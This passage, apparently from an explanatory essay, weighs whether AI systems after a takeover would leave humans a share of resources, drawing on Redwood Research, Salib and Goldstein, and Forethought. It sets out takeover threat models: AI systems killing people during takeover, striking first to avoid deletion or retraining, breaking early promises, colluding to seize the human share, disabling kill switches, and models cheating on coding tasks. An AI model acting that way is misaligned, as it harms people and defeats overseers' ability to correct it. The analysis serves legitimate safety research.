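Carl Shulman, co-author of the 0.01% proposal, replied in the comments that several superintelligent police per human would use few resources compared with the energy people need to live, and far fewer compared with a trillionth of all resources. Another comment in the debate, apparently also by Shulman, describes small drones that would watch each person and restrain dangerous acts, with controls built into every computer and robot. According to that comment, the materials needed would be a tiny part of the Solar System's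 resources.

Suppose each person had ten guards, each using 100 watts, as much as a human body. The guards for 8.2 billion people would use about 8 × 10¹² watts, or two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

An AI could expect to lose more from the risk that its guards fail than it uses on the guards themselves. If humans had a one-in-a-billion chance of building something that made the AI lose everything, the expected loss would equal that from five years of delay. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could push the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This is plausible for AI systems that already control all industry and weapons. Weaker AI systems still fighting for control could not rely on this, and Christiano thinks they might kill many people for that reason.

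The table compares the main costs. The last column assumes 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars.

| What the AI gives up | Part of the Sun's output | Part of all reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Clear ring, treating the Sun as a point | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁵ |
| Clear ring at Mercury's distance, one layer | 0.7% | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| Ten 100-watt guards per person | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ |
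| One month of delay | – | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year of delay | – | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A 0.01% share for humans | – | 10⁻⁴ |

Giving humanity a 0.01% share would require an AI to give up at least 100,000 times as many resources as Redwood Research estimates it would need to give up to preserve the Earth. Showing that an AI could spare the Earth at almost no loss therefore doesn't show that it could give up a percentage of the universe at almost no loss.

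### How an AI's motives affect what it would pay

**An indifferent AI** gives no weight to human survival. It would not give up even 10⁻³⁰ of its resources for it, as Yudkowsky says. It might still leave humans alone if killing them took more resources than it gained, but that would be luck and could change as its technology improved. Christiano thinks complete indifference is possible but a less likely cause of human extinction than war between AI systems, killings during a takeover, or preferences that conflict with human survival.

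**An AI with slight concern**, as Redwood Research uses the idea, will spend a small fixed fraction of its resources on keeping humans alive, perhaps between a trillionth and a billionth, no matter how rich it becomes. With a budget of one billionth, it could wait a month or even a year, but with one trillionth it could wait less than two days and would have to find a faster way to protect people or let them die.

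**An AI with linear value** compares human survival with everything else it could do with the same resources. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes gives an example in which the AI loses 1 unit of value for each human it kills, gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself, and gains only 10 from each star it gives to humans. Sparing 8 billion people is then worth as much to it as 8 million stars. The commenter concludes that it would slow its expansion a little to save them, but if it loses 80 billion stars by waiting a year, it would wait less than an hour. It would readily give up the Earth's sunlight, but it would lose 990 units on every additional star it gave to humans.

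| Price | Indifferent | Slight concern, budget of one billionth | Linear value, as in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap for the Earth's sunlight | refuses | pays | pays |
| One month of delay | refuses | pays | refuses |
| A 0.01% share | refuses | refuses | refuses |

A second commenter on the Redwood Research notes thinks we shouldn't expect an AI to set aside a fixed budget for humans. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the money on apples. An AI that slightly liked having humans around might likewise choose something it valued more every time it decided what to do with a galaxy. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that people's concern for others often does work like a fixed budget, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another reader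 thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would be so insensitive to scale.

A fixed budget would be odd in an AI that cared only about how much of something the universe finally contained. It would be less odd in an AI with rules about how to treat others, since a rule against killing doesn't weaken when there are more stars. How much an AI would give up to let humans survive therefore depends on which kind of concern training produces, and there is no direct evidence about that for a superintelligence.

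An AI with a budget for humans might still fail to protect them. Redwood Research discusses three such cases:

- **Impatience.** An AI that discounted the future by 3% a year, as a human investor might, would lose about 0.25% of its expected value by waiting a month. That is 150 million times the loss in galaxies. Redwood Research adds that impatient AI systems would have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept deals from humans.
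- **Competition.** If several AI systems are racing and output doubles every month, one that pauses for a month falls to half the size of its rivals. The pause costs AI systems as a group almost nothing, but it could ruin the one that makes it. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.
- **Neglect.** People and organisations rarely get around to very small priorities. A superintelligence might do better, though an AI with billions of other minor aims could also drop this one.

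Redwood Research estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least slight motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cares about them or because others would pay it to. It gives a 20% chance that this motivation would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is sufficient. After also counting deaths during the takeover, it estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, there is a 25% chance of human extinction, and about half of all people die on average. In a later comment on the notes, Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than one part in ten billion at only 35%. The commenter with the star example put the chance that AI systems would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. These numbers are personal judgments, and they differ by a large factor.

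### What slight concern would buy

An AI trying to save humans using as few resources as possible might not save the Earth. It could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as digital minds. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people only as digital minds might take about a trillionth of all resources, a thousand times less than its upper estimate for preserving the planet.

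Storing scans of people without running them would take even fewer resources. The AI would still need time to find and scan people before its industry killed them, but afterwards it would not have to feed them or guard against rebellion. For the people scanned, being stored forever and never run would be no better than death.

Records could also be useful for trade, since the AI might one day meet aliens who want humans. It might even engage in acausal trade, acting on a guess about what distant civilisations would do in return, although it could never contact them. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes argues that records would suit the widest range of buyers. Some might want a living civilisation and others an untouched sample, and an AI with good records could supply either by rebuilding the Solar System later. The commenter adds that even a buyer who wanted to help humans might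 give them a pleasant zoo rather than exactly what they asked for. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored brain-states to aliens, but says this isn't what most people have in mind when they ask whether it would leave them alone.

Greenblatt doubts that an AI would use the cheapest method of saving humans, which is to scan them. He thinks much of the motive for saving them, whether the AI's own or that of whoever paid it, would come from respect for what humans want, and many humans would regard being scanned without consent as death. Keeping them physically alive would not cost much more.

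None of these outcomes has to include a share that humans own. The commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* who expects AI systems to value humans in the abstract also calls survival through slight concern a fragile balance, because a little less concern would mean extinction and a little more would mean real power for humans. But by the estimates above, the range in between is quite wide. One billionth of an AI's resources might be enough to save the Earth, and a 0.01% share for humans would take 100,000 times as much.

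Redwood Research gives perhaps a 30% chance that keeping humans alive would make up more than a thousandth of an AI's motivation, which is over ten times the weight needed to justify giving humans a 0.01% share. But an AI that only wanted humans to stay alive could leave them the Earth and keep everything else.

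## Carrying human property rights over into an AI economy

Humans would depend less on an AI's generosity if they already owned the things it worked with. People, companies and governments own almost every factory, mine, power station and data centre today. If the law kept protecting that ownership, humans could live on profits and rents, much as retired people live on their savings, and would need no special guarantee.

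### Living on the returns from capital

Capital here means everything productive except labour, such as a barber's scissors or the machines in a factory. At present, capital needs workers to operate it. Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of national income.

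Robots able to do every job would end this balance. Extra robots would stay useful however many there were, and their owners' share of total income would rise towards 100%. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Labour's share of output falls to zero, and wages approach the value of the computing power that could do the same job. Both results are theoretical and describe who earns the income while property rights hold.

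If human property rights carried over, fortunes might stop changing in relative size. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument for this from the blog No Set Gauge. AI would do all the work, including founding companies, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so every fortune would grow at the same rate. The blog treats this as a threat to social mobility, but for humanity as a whole it would work like a guaranteed share. If humans owned nearly everything when AI systems took over the work, they would still own nearly everything after those systems had settled other galaxies, however evenly or unevenly they divided it among themselves.

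### How an ownership share shrinks

The argument fails if human fortunes grow even slightly more slowly than the rest. Suppose the economy's total capital doubles N times, and human capital grows at only a fraction 1 − λ of that rate. The shortfall λ could come from spending, taxes, fees, fraud or poor investments. Human capital then doubles (1 − λ)N times, and a share that began at s₀ falls to

s = s₀ × 2^(−λN).

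Physics limits N. If energy use roughly tracks the size of the economy, the economy can double about 44 times before it uses the Sun's whole output, and about 68 more times before it uses the output of 4 × 10²⁰ such stars. The table shows what remains of a share that started at 100%.

| Shortfall λ | Human share at the Sun's full output | Human share once AI systems use every reachable star |
|---|---|---|
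| 1% | 74% | 46% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 70 quadrillion |

To end up with 0.01%, humans would have to keep λ below about 12%. That could be hard even if nobody cheated them. A family that spent half its returns and reinvested the rest would have a λ of 50% compared with an AI that reinvested everything.

The same family would still become enormously rich, because its capital would double 56 times by the last row of the table, to 70 quadrillion times its starting value. Its standard of living could soar even as its share of the economy collapsed, unless the prices of land and energy rose faster than its wealth.

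Trammell and Patel describe this process among human investors. They argue that in the long run nearly everything goes to people who start rich, save most of their income and come close to following the Kelly rule, which means choosing investments that maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet at even odds that wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's money each round, which typically makes it grow by 2% a round. Someone who stakes 40% will slowly lose money, and someone who stakes nothing will stay where they are.

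If AI systems could own property, they might be better at saving and reinvesting than any human family. They have no children to raise, and Trammell and Patel note that an AI may be much easier to bind to a fixed policy than a person is. An AI that committed itself to reinvesting everything would gain on human owners every year without breaking any law.

### New kinds of capital

Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, gives reasons to expect a large shortfall. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowning aristocracies held most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry's great need for investment should have favored them. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures in most industrial countries, often peacefully. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and new people owned them. An AI economy may similarly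 create forms of capital that nobody owns today.

The aristocrats could perhaps have avoided this by selling land and buying a small part of every new business. The modern equivalent is an index fund, which holds shares in all the large listed companies. Millidge replies that no fund can hold the whole economy. Much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new firms, and some of them fund their expansion from profits and need little outside money. Trammell and Patel's figures support this. Firms with no publicly traded shares held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They add that AI might reverse the trend by making such firms easier to value or by pooling small savings.

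Investors would also know less than the AI systems they were funding. A feudal landlord could charge almost all of a farm's surplus as rent because harvests were fairly predictable. The landlord could not predict the profits of a factory built on the same land, so the factory owner kept much of them. Millidge judges from history, rather than from measurement, that existing owners in a growing economy capture far less than 99% of new value and probably less than half. A shortfall of that size would put humans in the bottom row of the table.

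The comparison is imperfect because industrialists had the legal right to own factories, while AI systems have no such right. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. Wealth that one human investor fails to capture therefore goes to another human, such as the firm's founder. Humanity's total share would fall only if AI systems gained property rights or took control of assets without them. Following the same logic, Millidge proposes that humans prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

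Humans could lose their economic lead without becoming poor. One reader of Millidge's essay guesses that more than 1% of Americans could still live comfortably on rents from land. Another agrees that humans will probably lose their economic power even in a peaceful transition, but does not think this is necessarily bad.

### Receiving income and controlling assets

Humans might lose practical control of companies long before they lose formal ownership. Managers usually know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and Millidge expects this gap to be much wider when AI systems manage firms that humans cannot understand.

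Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort plans for sharing out AI wealth by how much control they give citizens, starting with the least:

- **Philanthropy.** The owners of robots choose to support everyone else.
- **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
- **A sovereign wealth fund.** The state owns shares, votes as a shareholder and collects dividends even if a company moves abroad.
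- **Universal basic capital.** Each citizen owns shares directly, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- **Universal basic capital with "kill switches".** Each citizen can also redirect, shut down or destroy particular machines.

People who only receive income, such as a basic income, depend on someone else's decision to keep paying, and unlike workers, they can't strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already supports large numbers of old and disabled people whose work earns little. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because young voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas an AI has neither reason to protect people who cannot work.

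Kill switches would bring back something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho offer them mainly as an extreme illustration of the principle, and they acknowledge the immense risks of fitting vital infrastructure with ways to destroy it. A superintelligence might also disable the switches or build new machines without them.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep a say in government because technology may let many of them do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. A reader of their essay objects that such weapons are much more dangerous to people than to data centres in orbit. The reader adds that if the threat did work, a state run by machines would see a large, free human population as a danger and would want a smaller one.

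### Property without force behind it

A share certificate is an entry in a database that gives its owner control of part of a company because courts, police and ultimately armies will enforce it. If AI systems were stronger than all of these together, human property rights would last only as long as the AI systems chose to respect them.

Powerful debtors have often found it easier to remove their creditors than to pay them. Salib and Goldstein mention Edward I, who expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* raises a similar doubt about economic forecasts, arguing that economists who write about an AI economy tend to change one or two facts and leave the structure of society as it is, which makes most of their models "irrelevant or actively misleading".

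Property rights are more likely to survive if the strongest AI systems are law-abiding. Companies now train models to follow written specifications that require them to serve users well, stay within the law and accept the company's authority. If this training improved enough to work on a superintelligence, a chief executive who wanted to seize everything would have to either rewrite the specification in public, over the objections of shareholders and government, or persuade many employees to change it secretly. If nobody managed that, politicians could ask law-abiding AI systems how to keep society stable, and money, courts and companies might carry on largely because nobody had time to replace them.

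Current training falls far short of this standard. Models still cheat on some programming tasks, even though their specifications forbid it, and those specifications are written mostly for helpful assistants and barely address systems that could overthrow a government. The defence also works only if alignment succeeds, because a misaligned AI would have no reason to obey property law once it could safely ignore it. Humans who wanted a share as insurance against misaligned AI therefore could not rely on property law.

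Even a fully benevolent AI might not preserve today's property rights. It could decide that the distribution of wealth on the day it gained power was arbitrary and redistribute it. Large shareholders would lose wealth, but humans would not own less in total.

### Losing property within the law

An AI could take people's property without breaking a law. It could talk owners into bad sales, draft contracts that no human fully understood, or lobby to change the rules. People today protect themselves from clever sellers with lawyers and regulators who are about as intelligent as the sellers. Humans facing a superintelligence would need AI advisers at least as capable as the AI on the other side, and would need to be sure whose interests those advisers served.

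AI systems that controlled a government could also use taxes to take people's property. Many economists like land taxes because nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it in response. If the tax on each plot equalled what its most productive user would pay, someone living in a flat that could hold server racks would owe as much as a data centre would. A tax on matter could charge people for the carbon in their bodies.

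Such taxes can't raise more than the property earns in rent. If a landlord can rent out an acre for $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources now earn about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, so even a tax that took all of that would take none of the other 95%. A person with a typical mix of shares could pay the tax on a home out of dividends.

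That protection would weaken over time. Trammell and Patel presume that natural resources will earn close to 100% of income once technology is mature and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. A full tax on resources would then take almost everything from every owner, and humans would get something back only if they had a claim on the revenue. Lawmakers could exempt human holdings, but that would be a special guarantee, which ordinary property rights were supposed to make unnecessary.

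### Property rights for AI systems as a bargain

AI systems might respect human property if they had more to gain from peace than from taking it. Salib and Goldstein examine this possibility for misaligned AI systems of roughly human ability. A company that owns such a system can delete or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disable humans before they act. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with made-up scores, where only their order matters.

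| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

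A law that only protected AI systems from deletion would probably not be enough, because everything it gave them would come from humans. It does work in one version of the game, where humans exploit AI systems and score 3,500 while AI systems obey and score 1,500. But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer can succeed. AI systems would need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans would then get less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AI systems alone. AI systems would also know that humans would be tempted to withdraw the protection later.

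Salib and Goldstein instead want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies already do. A contract not to exterminate the other side would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts can enforce a small exchange, such as computing time in return for a vaccine design. In their model, each exchange gives both sides 3 points. After 1,667 exchanges they have 5,001 points each, more than either could get from a successful surprise attack.

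Peace is then stable if both sides expect it, but so is war. A side that trades while the other attacks still gets 0. If V is the total that each side expects from lasting trade, and q is the chance that the other side will also choose trade, then trading is the better choice only when

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

Each side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other would cooperate at V = 5,001, but only 17% sure at V = 10,000. Granting the rights could help even before much trade had taken place, because it would show AI systems that humans intended to cooperate.

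The figure of 1,667 exchanges assumes that both sides value a distant trade as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges. Discounting can also rule out peace, however. If each exchange is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − δ) points, which is less than 5,000 whenever the discount is more than 0.06% per exchange. A small risk in each round that trade will end for good has the same effect.

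Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade discourages violence, but the people involved had similar abilities and could all hurt one another.

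The bargain may not work for a superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could defeat humans with almost no losses and gained nothing from their work. They would therefore refuse AI systems any right to improve themselves, reproduce freely or keep their activities private, and would make the other rights conditional on not building up the means to harm people. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes a broader version, in which AI systems would own themselves and eventually have many of the legal rights of adult humans.

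Any version that lets AI systems own property also lets resources pass from humans to AI systems, which Millidge wants to prevent. Granting AI systems property rights might help humans keep the peace in the early years, but the same rights could later let AI owners become wealthier than humans.

### How much a likely winner would concede

A standard model of bargaining before a war shows what humans could demand as AI systems grew stronger. It comes from the political scientist James Fearon, whose 1995 article on the causes of war Salib and Goldstein cite. Let everything at stake add up to 1. An AI would win it all with probability p, and fighting would cost it c, measured as a fraction of the total. It can expect p − c from a war, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much. The most it will leave to humans is

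1 − (p − c) = (1 − p) + c.

In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. The first row of the table shows this example, with half of the damage assigned to the AI.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | Cost of war to the AI (c) | Most it would concede |
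|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 99% | 2% | 3% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001% | about 0.01% |

The last row happens to match the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggested, but it is the most humans could get. They might get much less, because their prospects in such a war would be so poor that they would do better to accept almost any offer.

The most an AI would concede to avoid a war can also be much smaller. If it stood to gain the reachable universe, a war that delayed its expansion by a year would reduce its gain by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. If it also had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the war, it would concede at most 1.2 billionths of the total. By Redwood Research's estimate, that would probably still be enough to preserve the Earth.

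All these figures assume that the AI values resources linearly. An AI with saturating value would give up far more, because it would strongly dislike any risk of losing everything. For example, on the curve where a 0.01% share already delivers 90% of the greatest possible value, an AI with p = 99.99% would give up as much as 90% of everything to avoid the one-in-10,000 chance of ending up with nothing.

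### Why an early promise may not last

Humans have more bargaining power before AI systems become overwhelmingly strong, so it seems sensible to agree on humanity's share of resources early, but the AI must still keep the agreement once it is stronger. Suppose an AI with a 50% chance of winning a conflict with humans promises them 40% of all resources forever. Some years later, its chance of winning has risen to 99.99%. Keeping the promise would now give it 60% of resources, while breaking it would give it more than 99.9% in expectation. The AI could have made the promise sincerely and still want to renegotiate, unless it valued keeping its word for its own sake.

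Humans who foresee this may attack while they still have a chance. Historians and political scientists call this danger a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who partly attributed the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Salib and Goldstein see the same danger between humans and AI systems. An AI that expected a preventive attack would have its own reason to strike first.

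Whether humans should take that gamble depends on how they value resources. Someone who values them linearly would prefer an expected 40% from fighting now to 0.01% later. Someone who gets 90% of the value from 0.01% of resources would prefer that small share to an even chance of losing everything. But the small share is the better choice only if the decline stops at 0.01%, and nothing in the model stops it there.

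Trade could slow the decline by making war more costly for the AI. If human work added 1% to the AI's income, killing or impoverishing humans would raise the cost of war, c, by about 1%, and humans could demand that much more. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could keep such trade going. For example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers and never has enough chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people eat food and don't use up chips. If energy were scarce instead, the AI would do the work itself, because it could do it with less energy than a human would need.

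The value of this trade to the AI probably shrinks as computing power grows. In Restrepo's model, human labour still earns a wage, but its share of output falls towards zero. The AI's loss from ending the trade should then become negligible compared with what it could seize.

Reputation may protect a small share for longer. If several AI systems trade with one another, one that robs humans may seem likely to rob its other partners too. Suppose it would lose 10% of its wealth if the others stopped trusting it. Seizing a 0.01% human share would then be a bad idea if the chance of that reaction were above 0.1%. Seizing a 40% share would be worthwhile even if the reaction were certain, because the gain would exceed the 10% loss.

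This protection could fail if the AI systems agreed on the seizure together. They could decide that property rights protect only AI systems, divide the human share among themselves and go on trusting one another as before. Trammell and Ho see a similar weakness in relying on philanthropy, since wealthy owners who support everyone else as a condition of cooperating could renegotiate the arrangement among themselves. AI systems that were unsure of their own future strength would have the most reason to refuse to take part, because each might one day be the weakest owner left. Millions of copies of one system with identical goals would not have this reason to refuse, and Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AI systems of this kind would act as a single decision-maker.

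## Enforcement of the share by AI systems

Humans could not defend a 0.01% share by force against AI systems that controlled industry and weapons. They might not notice a theft, because news from most of the share's galaxies could never reach Earth. Other AI systems would therefore have to guard the share, and they would need the power to stop a theft and a lasting reason to use that power.

### A ruling AI that values the share

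In the simplest arrangement, one AI is stronger than everything else and nobody has to police it, because it wants humans to keep their share. Training might produce some concern for humans by accident, but the slight concern that Redwood Research describes would be enough only for the AI to leave humans the Earth, not to give them 0.01% of all resources. Developers would probably have to instil a preference for the larger share on purpose.

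The essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes how a government that dominated the world could use AI to uphold a constitution, which could include a guaranteed human share. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue its enforcement. It would build every military and police robot to obey the same text and to defer to the AGI when the meaning is unclear. It would also store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places. As later versions learned more, it would load the original to check that their goals had not changed.

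*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that parties with different values could jointly design an AI whose goal is to uphold their compromise, and then arm it. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty this way if each could inspect the other's robots. Neither party could later change the terms alone, so the arrangement might stop an AI from renegotiating an early promise to humans once it is stronger. But humans would have to agree to the arrangement while they still had bargaining power, and they would have to verify the new AI's goals. The AI they were bargaining with might be much better at designing minds and could hide a flaw that no human would find.

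*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, written by an alignment researcher, proposes a narrower role for a ruling superintelligence, which would only keep the peace. The name comes from philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which only protects people from violence and theft. The AI would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences. It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, since nobody today would accept a treaty from 1700 that gave England the rest of the galaxy in return for Canada. The AI would keep these resources unclaimed until humans could negotiate a share, rather than giving them one itself.

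### How AI systems could preserve a rule

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This would make lock-in possible, meaning that a rule or distribution could be fixed so firmly that it lasts for a very long time. Past regimes often fell because a leader died, soldiers changed sides or a neighbour invaded. An AGI need not die, loyal copies of it could fill the whole army, and a world government would have no neighbours. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an institution is possible, and say little about how likely anyone is to create one.

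Part of the argument is ordinary computer engineering. Suppose an institution keeps n copies of a rule, where n is odd, and once a year repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has a chance p of becoming corrupted during the year, independently of the others, the chance that most of them are corrupted at once is roughly

C(n, k) × pᵏ, with k = (n + 1) / 2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. The table uses p = 1 in 1,000, which is far worse than real storage.

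| Copies | Chance of losing the rule in one year | Expected losses in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.035 |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 0.00013 |

Computation can have similar protection if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed grows only slightly faster than the computation. The machines must be far apart, because a meteorite that hits a data centre would destroy every machine in it.

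Even a perfectly preserved rule may not settle new cases. For example, a rule that humans keep 0.01% of all resources doesn't specify whether a newly discovered energy source counts. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing whole minds as well as text. An AI could spend years discussing borderline cases with the people who wrote the rule, and the institution could then start a fresh copy of that AI to consult whenever a dispute arose.

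Error correction also can't stop an AI's goals from changing as it learns, because it only preserves whatever state the AI is in. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and beliefs, and if an AI's goals are similar, new experience could shift them. An institution could limit this drift by resetting its AI systems often and having fresh copies supervise experienced ones. Before an important decision, it could brief several copies of the original in different ways and check whether they agreed. An extremely cautious institution could forbid new technology or new philosophy so that no unfamiliar questions came up.

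Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid, but are less sure about aligning the AI systems and preventing drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it doesn't encounter powerful aliens. Nobody has run an AI institution for even ten years, so there is no direct evidence for any of these durations.

### A supermajority of supportive digital minds

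Shulman and Bostrom suggest relying on a population instead of a ruler. Humans would create a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives and want to preserve the compromise between humans and digital minds. These minds would uphold its norms and institutions, and would design their successors to want the same.

If every digital mind had a vote, digital minds could soon outvote humans and rewrite the property system. But if most of them wanted humans to keep a share, majority rule would protect it. A conspiracy to divide the human share would also have to win over most of the population, whereas a single ruling AI could take the share if it changed its mind.

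A supermajority can disappear quickly if its opponents copy themselves faster. Suppose 99% of digital minds support the human share and 1% oppose it. If the opponents double every day while the supporters stay level, after a week there will be 128 opponents for every 99 supporters. To keep their majority, the supporters would have to control copying, or adopt a rule that Shulman and Bostrom mention, under which anyone who makes copies must share their own voting power with the copies.

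Small lapses in passing on support would also add up. If each generation passed its support to 99.9% of its successors and no lapse ever reversed, supporters would fall below two-thirds of the population after 406 generations and below half after 693. With a new generation every year, they would lose their two-thirds majority in about four centuries. The institution could prevent this by building each generation from a stored original instead of from its parents. About 0.1% of each generation would still lapse, but the losses would not accumulate.

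Shulman and Bostrom offer this as one possible approach but don't say how large the supermajority should be or how it would deal with armed opponents. If 1% of digital minds controlled the weapons, the views of the other 99% might not matter.

### Why punishment fails across millions of light-years

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains why punishing crimes after they happen, as governments on Earth usually can, would not work between galaxies. If AI systems seized a human settlement in the Andromeda galaxy, news of it would take about 2.5 million years to reach us, and a fleet would need at least as long to get there. The AI systems could use the stars for five million years before anyone challenged them. The inhabitants of each galaxy would also prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the expedition to others.

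History suggests a much shorter limit. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. The delay to Andromeda is ten million times longer. Nobody knows how quickly control weakens beyond three months. Digital minds might be more patient than colonial governors, but that would not shorten the delay.

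Punishing theft is harder still if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. Thieves who had fortified a system could then keep it forever. The same advantage would help humans who already held their territory, but they would still rely on AI systems to run their defences, and those systems could turn against them.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a short code in the colony the probe founds. The code would protect property rights and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise, the inhabitants could govern themselves as they liked. Forethought does not propose a share for humans, but if humans owned 0.01% of the stars, the rule on property would cover that share.

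Nobody may send out a probe until the nightwatchman and its code are ready. Forethought would allow a long delay so that people could think carefully about the code and learn which dangers it must prevent. A delay of 1,000 years would put only about one five-millionth of the reachable universe out of range. Slow probes, or probes that cannot copy themselves, might not need a nightwatchman. But one must be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory, because a nightwatchman sent later might be too slow to catch the settlers or too weak to control them.

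On arrival, the nightwatchman AI keeps a decisive advantage, meaning enough power that nobody in the colony could successfully resist it. It monitors industrial growth and checks that every new superintelligence either shares its goals or cannot interfere. It also audits how people use computers and other resources, because a computer simulating torture may look much like any other from the outside.

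A colony may send out its own probes, but each must carry a copy of the nightwatchman. If the first probes from the Solar System carry one and no copy ever fails, every later colony will have one. The nightwatchman also enforces any limits on racing, so that settlers do not burn up whole stars to reach new territory slightly sooner. It would stop a probe from leaving an AI-owned star system to seize a star that belongs to humans.

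**Updates.** Legitimate authorities can change the code, for example after a vote or when scientists discover a new way to destroy the universe. Changes travel at the speed of light, so they can't reach colonies in galaxies that cosmic expansion has carried out of range. A change adopted a billion years from now would miss about a fifth of the galaxies now within reach, which would keep the old code. Forethought expects few updates about new dangers, because science would be nearly complete before the first launch.

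**Switching off.** The nightwatchmen could shut down once settlers had reached every available star system and the expansion of the universe had moved the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. Forethought thinks most of the lives in the universe might come after that point, so only a small fraction of all lives would be lived under surveillance.

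Switching off the nightwatchman would be safe for only some kinds of human share. It would be safe if humans owned a whole isolated galaxy, because they would have no neighbours left. But if they received one star system in every 10,000 by lottery, they would still have AI systems all around them, because gravity holds a galaxy together however far the universe expands. They would need the nightwatchman for as long as they lived there.

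The nightwatchmen could also enforce contracts between distant parties. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth, who agrees to produce pleasure for Andy in Andromeda if Andy runs digital copies of Earl. Without an enforcer in Andromeda, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated. Humans could use the same service to rent out a galaxy they could never visit, but if it was too far away to send goods, they would have to accept rent in another form.

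### How reliable the enforcers would have to be

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", by which it means that the expected number of failures, over all colonies and the whole future, should be far below one. With 4 × 10²⁰ stars and a nightwatchman at each, every one of them would need a lifetime chance of failure well under

1 / (4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁻²¹.

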